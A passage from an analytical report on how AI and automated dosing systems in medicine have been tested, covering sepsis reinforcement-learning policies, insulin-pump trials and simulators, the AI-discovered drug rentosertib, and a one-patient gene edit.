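Some of the same researchers later worked with safety engineers at the University of York. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four actions that doctors would usually consider dangerous. One was giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Another was giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The other two were giving too little fluid and giving too much.

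They then compared three policies at 984,269 decision points in the records. Doctors had taken one of the four actions 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. After the team retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each such action, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

This is progress on a narrow question. Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. The retrained policy still chose an action from the list nearly 19,000 times, because a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. A fixed rule outside the learned policy, like the low-glucose cut-off in an insulin pump, could block every action on the list, including the few that were justified.

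The estimated values in the same paper are hard to believe. They were 99.5 for the original AI, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for the doctors. On the original study's scale from −100 to +100, these values would mean that almost no patients die under the AI and half die under the doctors, but the actual death rate in the original data was 22.5%.

### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study addressed the simpler question of when to start the drug vasopressin in *septic shock*, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids. Patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first. Doctors may then add vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it chose whether to start vasopressin.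 The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen).

In 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87%, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Importance sampling favoured the policy. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (confidence interval 9% to 27%).

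The study improves on the AI Clinician by using hourly data, a single yes-or-no decision and three outside datasets. But the result depended on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently. The association with survival lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight.

That reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in norepinephrine. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC’S of AI* that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. Twenty reductions would offset the penalty, and fewer would if the death came late, because the policy discounts future rewards by 1% an hour. A 20-point penalty after 120 hours counts for about 6 points at the start. Nobody has shown that the vasopressin policy made this trade, but a reward that allows it needs checking.

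Confounding also remains possible, because the data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of following the policy and the risk of death by about 46%. It doesn't seem impossible that differences in early care had effects that large. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are less encouraging than the records. According to Murray and colleagues, they show a 5% lower risk of death, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase.

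No published trial appears to have let either the AI Clinician or the vasopressin policy guide treatment of real patients. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that the AI Clinician's developers next planned to use a mock intensive care unit, where they could watch how doctors respond to its advice without endangering anyone. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the vasopressin researchers plan to use their model in hospitals. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and concludes that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

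One trial tests the idea behind the vasopressin policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Hospitals alternate between recommending vasopressin once other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and recommending it only once they reach 0.4. If fewer patients die with the earlier start, doctors will have good reason to start earlier, but they could do that with a fixed threshold and no AI. To justify using the learned policy, researchers would have to compare it with the better of the two thresholds.

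### Simulated patients

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the standard simulator for type 1 diabetes, known as UVA/Padova. Its equations model how glucose moves from a meal into the blood and tissues, and how insulin moves from under the skin to the organs it acts on. It also simulates glucose sensor errors. The developers created 300 virtual people (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by varying quantities such as sensitivity to insulin.

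In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop insulin systems. Animal experiments are slow, and a few animals can't represent the range of human responses to insulin. A virtual trial can run the same algorithm on 300 simulated patients and include a meal whose carbohydrates were badly miscounted or a huge overdose of insulin. Developers still had to test their systems in humans afterwards.

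The simulator's first version kept each person's insulin sensitivity constant throughout the day and poorly modelled how hormones counter low glucose. Later versions improved on both. A standard run still leaves out infections, blocked tubes and forgotten meal entries unless the experimenter adds them. The simulator also predicts glucose over days, not eyesight or survival over decades, so its results cover only a surrogate for those outcomes.

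The developer must also choose a reward, and a poor choice can go unnoticed in a simulator because nobody gets hurt. For example, suppose two insulin policies earn one point for each glucose reading in the normal range. The first keeps 230 of the day's 288 readings in range and causes no dangerous lows. The second keeps 245 in range, but every night glucose spends half an hour, or six readings, low enough to cause a seizure. The second policy scores 15 points higher, and its virtual patient shows no harm from the lows unless the developer has programmed seizures into the simulation.

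Subtracting points for each dangerous reading can correct this, but only if the penalty is large enough. With six such readings a night, the second policy would still score higher with a penalty of 2 points. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points to reverse the order. Festor and colleagues had to find their 30-point penalty by trial and error. The developer also has to anticipate the danger, since a penalty for low glucose doesn't prevent a harm that the simulator leaves out.

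### A digital twin with a learning policy

The equations in the UVA/Padova simulator draw on decades of experiments on how the body handles glucose. Most conditions have no such equations, so developers train a model on data and use it as the simulated patient. Scoring a policy in the same model it was trained in is risky, because training favours actions whose benefits the model overestimates. When Gottesman and colleagues did this with their sepsis policy, the score implied no deaths and an average stay less than half the real one, in a group of patients of whom 21% had died.

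*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) combines a digital twin with a policy that keeps learning during use. The twin predicts how a patient's measurements will change after each treatment. A second model estimates the benefit, which serves as the policy's reward. Five versions of the policy's scoring network rate every option, and if they disagree too much, the system requests an expert's input. Separate fixed rules block treatments that conflict with the patient's vital signs.

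A program generated all 10,000 patients, each with ten characteristics, such as blood pressure, glucose and age, and five possible treatments with names like "Med A" and "Combo". Qin and colleagues trained the twin on these synthetic patients and then scored the policies inside it. Their policy scored an average of 37.7 points, with a confidence interval from 35.3 to 39.5. Three of the four competing methods scored between 36.7 and 37.5, so its advantage over them may be due to chance.

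The safety scores are even less help in deciding which policy to trust. All five methods passed the safety rules on 99.9% of steps, including one whose average reward was less than half that of the others, so the scores can't show which methods are safer. The rules also use the same kind of invented measurements as the rest of the experiment, so passing them doesn't show that a real patient would have been safe.

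To keep the twin stable, its designers limited the change in any measurement to 5% of its full range per step. A simulated patient's blood pressure can therefore fall gradually but can't collapse, so a policy tested only in this twin never faces a sudden emergency. Errors also accumulate, so the twin's average squared error was about 13 times as large five steps ahead as one step ahead, and simulations could run for 50 steps.

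Qin and colleagues tested one kind of change during use. After 1,000 steps, they added the equivalent of about 22 years to each new patient's age, and the system kept running and updating. It responded in about a thousandth of a second. These results are useful to engineers checking whether the software works fast enough for bedside use. They don't show that it would choose well for real older people, who differ from younger people in more than their recorded age.

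Even in the simulation, the system requested an expert's opinion on 13% of steps, which another program supplied. If the system made a decision every five minutes, as an insulin pump does, a real clinician would have to answer about 38 requests a day for each patient.

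## Controlled trials of systems that adjust treatment

Researchers have tested automated insulin delivery on real patients as well as on past records and simulated patients. Several groups have compared it with ordinary treatment in randomised trials, mostly in patients living at home. How far their results apply to other AI systems depends partly on what the pump does every five minutes.

### One control step

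A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and software forecasts how the level will change. The software calculates how much insulin would bring the forecast to the target, subtracts earlier insulin that has yet to act, and checks the result against its limits. It then sets how much the pump delivers, or stops the pump if the forecast is too low.

The subtraction matters because insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly. Suppose one unit lowers a woman's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre, but has no effect for the first 20 minutes and then takes hours to finish working. Her glucose is 200 and her target is 120, so she needs 2 units. A controller that uses only the latest reading gives 2 units, gets a reading of 200 again five minutes later, and gives 2 more. If it repeats this every five minutes, it has given 8 units after 15 minutes, enough to lower her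 glucose by 320 from a starting level of 200.

Smaller doses don't solve the problem. Suppose the controller gives a tenth of the apparent need at each reading, starting with 0.2 units, and each dose acts evenly over 200 minutes once the delay has passed. If nothing else affects her glucose, it takes nearly three hours to reach 120. By then the controller has given about 4.7 units instead of the 2 she needed. Even if it stops then, the insulin already under her skin would lower her glucose to about 13, far below the level at which people lose consciousness.

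A better controller tracks *insulin on board*, the insulin it has delivered that has not yet acted. Five minutes after delivering 2 units, it again calculates a need for 2 units, subtracts the 2 on board and gives none.

This works only if the controller knows how strongly insulin affects the person that day. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of someone who exercises hard straight after a meal. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so the usual dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar. If exercise doubled insulin's effect on the woman above, her 2 units would lower her blood sugar from 200 to 40.

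Limiting the dose reduces the harm when a system underestimates insulin's effect. Control-IQ, for example, gives only 60% of the dose calculated to bring glucose to 110 mg/dL. If a patient's glucose is forecast to reach 200 mg/dL and each unit of insulin normally lowers it by 40, she gets 1.35 units instead of 2.25. If exercise had doubled the insulin's effect, the full dose would take her glucose to 20 mg/dL, and the reduced dose would take it to 92.

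Stopping the flow is the last protection, but a weak one. A pump that carries only insulin can't counteract what it has already delivered, so the wearer has to eat sugar.

### Three trials of insulin loops

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested Control-IQ in 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US university centres. For 26 weeks, 112 people used Control-IQ and the other 56 used a pump and a glucose sensor without it. The main outcome was *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, time in range was 11 percentage points higher with Control-IQ, or 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL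 than the control group.

Other trials have found similar results. A meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, estimated the gain at about 12 points and found no clear reduction in daytime lows.

Nobody in either group of the 2019 trial had severe low glucose, which the researchers defined as needing help from someone else because of altered consciousness. One person using the loop developed *diabetic ketoacidosis*, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. This happened because the tubing that carries insulin under the skin failed, which can cause harm even when the algorithm calculates the right dose.

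Patients still entered their meals and could run the pump without the automation. Nobody checked individual doses, but staff reviewed the device data at nine scheduled visits and phone calls. The trial therefore tested unsupervised dosing under fairly close medical care, which many users of such a pump will not have.

The algorithm did not learn during the trial, but its software changed. In March 2019 the researchers suspended the closed loop because of an error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The suspension affected 33 patients for up to four weeks, until they received an update over the internet. The error caused no serious adverse events, but any testing done before the trial had missed it, even though the system was far simpler than most of what people now call AI.

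The iLet, which its developers call a bionic pancreas, leaves fewer decisions to the wearer. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) tested it in 219 people aged 6 and over for 13 weeks, while another 107 continued their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. The comparison was harder than in the Control-IQ trial because 30% of the usual-treatment group already used a hybrid closed loop.

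The iLet's algorithm retuned itself throughout the trial to adapt doses to each wearer, using a method its developers had designed in advance. Wearers could describe a meal as "usual", "more" or "less" and move the glucose target up or down by 10 mg/dL, but they could not change or add a dose. Someone who disagreed with a dose had little choice but to stop using the pump. Nineteen people (9%) stopped before the end of the trial, though not necessarily for that reason.

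Average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the iLet, the same gain as in the Control-IQ trial. A pump can apparently control glucose well without carbohydrate counts or a doctor's settings.

There were ten episodes of severe low blood sugar with the iLet and three with usual treatment, or 17.7 and 10.8 for every 100 people treated for a year. With so few episodes, chance could easily explain the difference. A later meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas in Patients*, describes the incidence in the two groups as similar, but its odds ratio is 2.22, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 5.94. That range includes both slightly lower odds with the iLet and nearly six times the odds, so the iLet's effect on severe lows is unknown.

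The total count of adverse events is nearly useless for comparing the two treatments. Russell and colleagues recorded 244 with the iLet and 10 with usual treatment, mostly because the trial's rules required staff to report failed tubing only in the iLet group. Only that group also received meters for ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. Despite the higher count, iLet users spent less time with very high glucose than the usual-treatment group.

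Two children needed a prescription for additional long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even when the iLet was giving the most its algorithm allowed. A hard limit prevents an overdose but leaves some people undertreated, and a person has to notice them because the system won't. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* summarises a 13-week extension in which 90 people from the usual-treatment group switched to the iLet. One child developed ketoacidosis after the tubing failed. There were no cases of ketoacidosis in the main trial.

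The third trial, CREATE, tested software that people with diabetes had written for themselves and shared freely. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 97 people in New Zealand, about half of them children, to an open-source closed loop or to a pump and sensor without automation. In the last two weeks of the 24-week trial, time in range was 14 percentage points higher with the loop, or 3 hours 21 minutes more a day. No one in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, but two people left the closed-loop group because their devices kept losing connection.

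CREATE is good evidence that an algorithm can work without a large company's backing. It is weaker evidence about the systems people build at home, because Burnside and colleagues tested only one modified version of an Android app, with one standard algorithm and one model of pump. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) notes that this family of algorithms has more adjustable settings than any other. Wearers can override many settings, including those that keep them safe.

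### Leaving out the meal

The insulin delay does the most damage at meals. Sugar from a glass of juice raises glucose faster than insulin can lower it, so a system that waits for the rise doses too late. If it then gives a large dose to catch up, the insulin may still be working after the sugar has been absorbed. Wearers of the commercial hybrid loops avoid this by entering the meal into the system. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people forget to do this and misjudge how much carbohydrate they are eating.

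The most useful trial so far, CLOSE-IT, tested what happens when people stop entering their meals. Lal and colleagues report its preliminary results. Adults with type 1 diabetes used an open-source loop for 12 weeks and entered their meals. Researchers then randomly assigned half of them to stop entering meals for another 12 weeks. At the end, time in range was 66% without meal entries and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 points lower without entries, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

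The result met the trial's preset standard for being no worse, but a loss of 6.2 points would be almost an hour and a half a day. Some people would mind that, though others would gladly accept it to stop counting carbohydrates. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Its participants also had three months to get used to the system, so a beginner might do worse.

A smaller trial, Pancreas4ALL, compared three ways of handling meals in 16 adolescents at a residential camp. Each spent three days entering carbohydrates, three days describing meals roughly and three days entering nothing, in random order. The researchers kept the software unchanged. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three periods. A trial this small and short could have caught an obvious failure, but it had little chance of detecting a modest difference.

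Lal and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop or test the open-source software, are optimistic about these systems. They acknowledge that a wearer who doesn't have to announce meals must still deal with exercise, illness and broken equipment. In January 2026 they wrote that no commercial system had clearance for use without meal announcements.

CamAPS HX, an app from the British company CamDiab, also needs no meal entries. Researchers have tested it in people whose glucose was well above target. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes a trial in 26 adults with type 1 diabetes, who each used the app for eight weeks and their usual pump for another eight, in random order. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a similar trial in 24 teenagers. The app works out the wearer's insulin sensitivity by itself and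 adjusts to it. Wearers can press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make it deliver more or less insulin, although staff told the teenagers not to do so routinely. Wearers have less to do at mealtimes than with the iLet, but more control if they want it.

Trials have also tested the same app in type 2 diabetes. One enrolled people on dialysis, whose failed kidneys make insulin harder to dose. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, 26 people spent 20 days on the app and 20 days on conventional insulin, in random order. Time in range was 53% with the app and 38% without it, and time below 70 was very low in both periods.

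One person in that trial had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the app period. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports that the loop had been off for the 24 hours before it. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, but patients use the whole system, including on days when the loop isn't working. A developer who counts harms only while the algorithm is running will miss any caused by handing control back to a person who is out of practice.

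In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that time in the target glucose range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. This is about twice the gain in type 1 diabetes, but it doesn't imply twice the health benefit. In the ACCORD trial, more people with type 2 diabetes died with intensive glucose lowering than with standard treatment. The automated systems lower glucose much less aggressively than the ACCORD doctors did, so there is no particular reason to expect the same result, but trials that measure glucose for a few weeks can't rule it out. The planned COYOTE trial (protocol: *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*) will be larger and longer, with 244 people over 26 weeks, but its main outcome is still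 HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose.

### Systems that retune themselves

The iLet and CamAPS HX both adjust to the wearer, but their trials can't show how much the adjustment contributes, because the comparison groups had a different device or none. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, a trial at McGill University in Montreal, was better designed to measure this. All participants injected insulin several times a day and received an app for 12 weeks. In one group an algorithm changed the app's background and mealtime insulin settings every week, and in the other the settings stayed as prescribed. Any difference between the groups should therefore come mainly from the weekly changes.

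The McGill system is slower than a pump because it changes its settings only once a week. It is also easier to override, since patients give themselves every injection and can refuse a dose that looks wrong. But they may not recognise a bad setting, because they use the app to help with insulin doses that are hard to work out.

All of these systems adjust quantities that their designers chose in advance, such as a person's sensitivity to insulin. A reinforcement learning system can have thousands of internal numbers with no such meaning, so an engineer can't set a sensible limit on each one. Chirath Hettiarachchi of the Australian National University develops such systems for insulin and for electrical brain stimulation in depression. In a November 2025 talk, *Algorithms Among Us*, he said his algorithms "are not among us yet", which he welcomed because it leaves more time to prepare. He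 regards medical AI that keeps updating itself in use as high-risk, and would rather have clinicians learn from such algorithms first and consider full automation later.

### What carries over to other systems

Four features of the insulin loop probably explain much of its success. It gets a new reading every five minutes, and the effect of a dose shows up within hours. It controls only one drug. The amount it can deliver is limited. Its developers set fixed rules for how it works, including how it adapts.

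This argument rests more on engineering than on trial results. The trials tested complete systems, and no ethics committee would let researchers remove the low-glucose cut-off from half the pumps to measure its effect. Some data from the Control-IQ trial do support the argument. The largest gain came at about 5 a.m., when people had gone hours without eating and the algorithm was aiming for a lower glucose. Median time in range at that hour was 89% with the loop and 62% without it. The loop works best when little disturbs glucose and there is time to correct errors. Meals remain hard because they disturb glucose and leave little time for correction.

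Improving a quickly measured signal doesn't prove that a treatment helps patients, as the deaths in the CAST heart trial showed. For insulin, the DCCT trial had already shown that lowering glucose protects the eyes in type 1 diabetes. But the DCCT lowered HbA1c by about 2 percentage points, whereas the Control-IQ pump lowered it by 0.33 and the iLet by 0.5. The pumps' benefit to eyesight is therefore likely to be real but smaller, and no trial of them has lasted long enough to measure it.

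The insulin trials are therefore most relevant to a device that gives one well-understood drug, continuously measures a trustworthy marker and can't exceed a safe dose. They are much less relevant to Nolla's acne app in Utah. Its short list of treatments limits what it can do, but its feedback comes from a weekly check-in. The trials offer no support for a chatbot that tells people how to inject peptides, because it has no sensor and nobody knows the safe dose. The success of insulin pumps suggests that unsupervised dosing can be made safe in some cases, but I would put little weight on it beyond those.

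### What trials of this size miss

The most serious gap in these trials is in detecting rare harms. When researchers see no cases of a harm among n people, the true risk could be as high as about 3 in n. None of the 112 people using Control-IQ had a severe low in six months, so the true risk over six months could have been up to about 2.7%. A trial of this size would almost certainly record no deaths from a harm that kills one user in 10,000 each year, though that harm would kill 100 people a year among a million users.

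A trial may record too few harms to compare its groups reliably. In the iLet trial, severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 people a year with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care. If those were the true rates, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for 13 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial had 219 people in the iLet group and 107 in the standard-care group.

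Software faults add up in a similar way. Ngabonziza and colleagues warn that a situation too unusual to appear in testing will occur if people use a system for long enough. The closed-loop group in the Control-IQ trial used the system for a total of 20,286 days, or about 5.8 million decisions at one every five minutes. A fault that occurs once in 100 million decisions would have had about a 6% chance of appearing in the trial, but would occur about 105 times a year among 100,000 users.

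Studies done after a product goes on sale can fill part of this gap because they include more people and follow them for longer. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* followed users for 12 months and found lower rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis than in historical data. These results are encouraging, but people who get a new pump may differ from those in the older records, and diabetes care has improved in other ways. Reports of device failures and recalls are another source of evidence, but they also have limitations.

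Trial volunteers are also unusual. When they joined the Control-IQ trial, 79% of participants already used a pump and 70% a glucose sensor, far more than among people with type 1 diabetes generally. Of those who reported household income, about 61% had at least $100,000 a year. Brown and colleagues found similar benefits in people new to the devices, which is partly reassuring, and the iLet trial was more diverse. But the same algorithm poses different risks to someone who lives alone, can't afford spare sensors and has nobody to call at night.

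In both of those trials, people with the new device also had many more unscheduled contacts with staff. In the iLet trial, the iLet group had 64 unscheduled visits and the other group had 12. Because the iLet group was larger, this is about two and a half times as many per person. Some of these contacts may have prevented harm that would occur in ordinary use. The participants also knew which treatment they had, since nobody can disguise a pump that sets its own doses, and this may have changed how carefully they looked after themselves.

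Finally, a trial tests only the software version in use at the time. Some open-source systems now offer a feature that changes the estimate of insulin sensitivity from recent doses and glucose trends. Someone who switches it on is no longer using the standard algorithm that CREATE tested, even if the app has the same name. Makers of commercial pumps also release updates, and repeating a six-month trial for each one would delay improvements, including safety fixes like the one in 2019. Rerunning old cases in a simulator can catch only some of the errors that an update introduces.

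## Human testing of drugs, gene therapies and embryos chosen with AI

When AI helps design a drug or gene therapy, or choose an embryo, its role ends before anyone receives the treatment. Researchers can then test the result like any other treatment, without understanding how the AI arrived at it. A drug molecule also stays the same after its trial, whereas the software in an insulin pump can change. Patients can stop taking a drug, but they cannot reverse a gene edit or an embryo transfer.

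### What AI contributes to a drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a *target*, usually a protein, and changing what it does. AI can suggest the target, the molecule or both. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes rentosertib, for which the company's software did both. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs scar for no known reason. Patients survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025). (PUMCH is the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial.)

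To find a drug target, Insilico trained its models on patients' genetic and metabolic data, scientific reports and clinical trial results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that the developers also filtered for proteins that a small, patentable molecule could probably block. The enzyme TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers already knew of it, but nobody had tested a drug against it for fibrosis. Another program then generated molecules to fit TNIK's binding pocket. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, each molecule had to form a hydrogen bond at one point in the pocket and fill its deepest part with a water-repelling group of atoms.

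*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. People set the filters and goals, and chemists had to make and test the molecules. Insilico Medicine (2025) says that each of its projects takes about 60 to 200 molecules. That may be far fewer than usual, but it also means that most of them weren't good enough.

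A molecule that fits its target perfectly can still fail in people. It may also attach to a protein in the heart, or the liver may turn it into something poisonous. The right dose depends on how much of the drug the gut absorbs and how quickly the body removes it. And the drug will help only if TNIK, its target, drives the disease in patients, which no measure of fit can show. Insilico reports that all 22 of its candidates from 2021 to 2024 reached the safety studies required before human trials, but the company acknowledged in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed clinical testing.

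### How a first human trial limits harm

Researchers usually calculate the first human dose from animal tests. Suppose the highest dose that doesn't harm rats is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Small animals clear most drugs faster than people do, so the usual conversion divides this by about 6, giving 8 mg per kilogram. A safety factor of at least 10 reduces that to 0.8 mg per kilogram, or about 50 mg for someone who weighs 60 kg.

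The dose then rises in steps. A small group takes a single dose, and a new group gets a higher one only after the researchers have reviewed the first group's results. Later groups take repeated doses. The plan for testing an inhaled version of rentosertib follows this pattern, with about 80 participants, some of them patients (Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026)).

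Researchers also leave time between dosing the first participants, so that a dangerous reaction harms one person instead of several. This precaution became much more common after a disastrous trial in London in 2006. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody meant to activate certain immune cells, about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals, but human immune cells reacted far more violently. By the time the first man fell ill, the other five had already received the drug. All six had organ failure but survived.

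Before a trial, researchers write *stopping rules* for when dosing must end. For example, the trial might stop if one person has a life-threatening reaction that the drug probably caused. Writing the rule in advance keeps a team that has spent years on a drug from explaining the reaction away. These safeguards don't depend on how the molecule was designed, so they protect people about as well from an AI's mistakes as from a chemist's. They work best against harms that appear within hours or days, and are much weaker against a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

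### Rentosertib in patients

After safety tests that included a trial in 78 healthy people, researchers tested rentosertib in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. They randomly assigned the patients to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and 17 people took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was in which group. About half the patients also took one of the two standard drugs, which slow the disease but don't reverse it.

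The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Diarrhoea and abnormal liver results were the most common side effects, each in 14.8% of patients, which matches 8 of the 54 people on the drug. PUMCH reports no serious safety issues, whereas Insilico says serious adverse events were rare. Both say the side effects went away when patients stopped the drug. A harm that none of the 54 experienced could still affect about one patient in 18.

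The trial attracted attention for its lung function result. *Forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). This is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease. But combining the two results gives a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from roughly 11 ml worse than placebo to 248 ml better, so the trial alone isn't enough to rule out that the drug has no benefit for the lungs.

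Another reason for caution is that the 60 mg group was the best of three. Even if rentosertib had no effect, the best of three groups this size would, on average, appear to gain nearly 40 ml by chance. Insilico describes the improvement as dose-dependent, but patients on 30 mg twice a day took the same daily amount as the 60 mg group and gained less. The measurement is also noisy. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment, and one such error in a group of 17 moves the average by 35 ml. Insilico sensibly repeated the analysis without those two patients.

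Lung capacity is a surrogate measure for survival and how patients feel, and the trial's evidence about how they felt was mixed. PUMCH highlights less coughing and a two-point rise in quality of life in the 60 mg group, but AJMC reports that the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive".

A trial now under way should settle much of this. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) describes a plan to treat 320 patients with rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If the groups are equal in size and the readings vary as much as before, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups will shrink from about ±130 ml to ±43 ml. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years even if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

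The same announcement mentions a study in which rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six *ageing clocks*, programs that estimate age from molecules in the body. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Insilico had used ageing clocks to help choose TNIK as the drug's target. Blocking TNIK might well lower the age such clocks estimate, whether or not anyone lives longer.

### A treatment for one infant

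Some diseases are so rare that no company could fill a trial like that. CPS1 deficiency, which prevents the liver from clearing ammonia, affects about one person in 1.3 million, according to *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy (*In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*).

One such baby had a single wrong letter in the CPS1 gene, a T in place of a C, which made his cells stop building the protein before it was complete. Scientists made a *base editor*, a molecule that can change one DNA letter without cutting both strands. Tiny fat particles carried instructions for making the editor to his liver, and a short piece of RNA guided it to the right place in the DNA. There it changed the A opposite the faulty T into a G, so the cell would restore the C.

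The team designed and made the baby's treatment within six months of his birth, according to *CRISPR Technology*. They first tested it in cells with his mutation, in mice and in monkeys. Because he was the only participant, they staggered his doses instead of staggering participants. He received 0.1 mg per kilogram at about seven months of age and 0.3 mg per kilogram about a month later. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine. His liver enzymes rose temporarily, but *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports no serious adverse events.

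AI seems to have played little or no part in this case, although people often mention it alongside AI-designed medicine. A genetic test had already identified the target, and the base-pairing rules of DNA largely determine the guide. AI might be more useful for predicting where else in the genome an editor could make unwanted changes, although someone would still have to check cells for those changes.

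Without a comparison patient, doctors have to judge the treatment against what usually happens. After treatment, the patient had infections without the dangerous rise in ammonia that a viral infection could have caused before. This is quite persuasive evidence that the treatment helped, because it fixed a known cause and several things improved at once. The evidence can't show whether the edit will cause harm in 20 years.

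In November 2025 two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, proposed the *plausible mechanism pathway*, a route to approval for treatments of this sort. A developer must identify the specific biological fault, aim the treatment at it, know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the treatment hit its target, and show that patients improve. After success in several patients in a row, each treated with their own version, the developer could seek approval, and would then have to keep monitoring for harm.

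The case for testing a treatment without a control group is strong when one known mutation causes the disease and untreated patients reliably get worse. This approach is much less suited to most targets that an AI finds. Nobody knows what causes idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, so the role of TNIK, a target found with AI, is a hypothesis that needs to be tested against a control group. The heart drugs in the CAST trial also had a plausible mechanism, but patients who took them died more often than patients given a placebo.

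### Ranking embryos by their appearance

IVF often produces several embryos, and the laboratory has to choose which one to transfer first. An embryologist normally grades them by how they look under a microscope. iDAScore, made by the Danish company Vitrolife, instead scores a time-lapse film of each embryo's first days. Its developers trained it on 115,832 embryos but knew the outcome of transfer for only 14,644.

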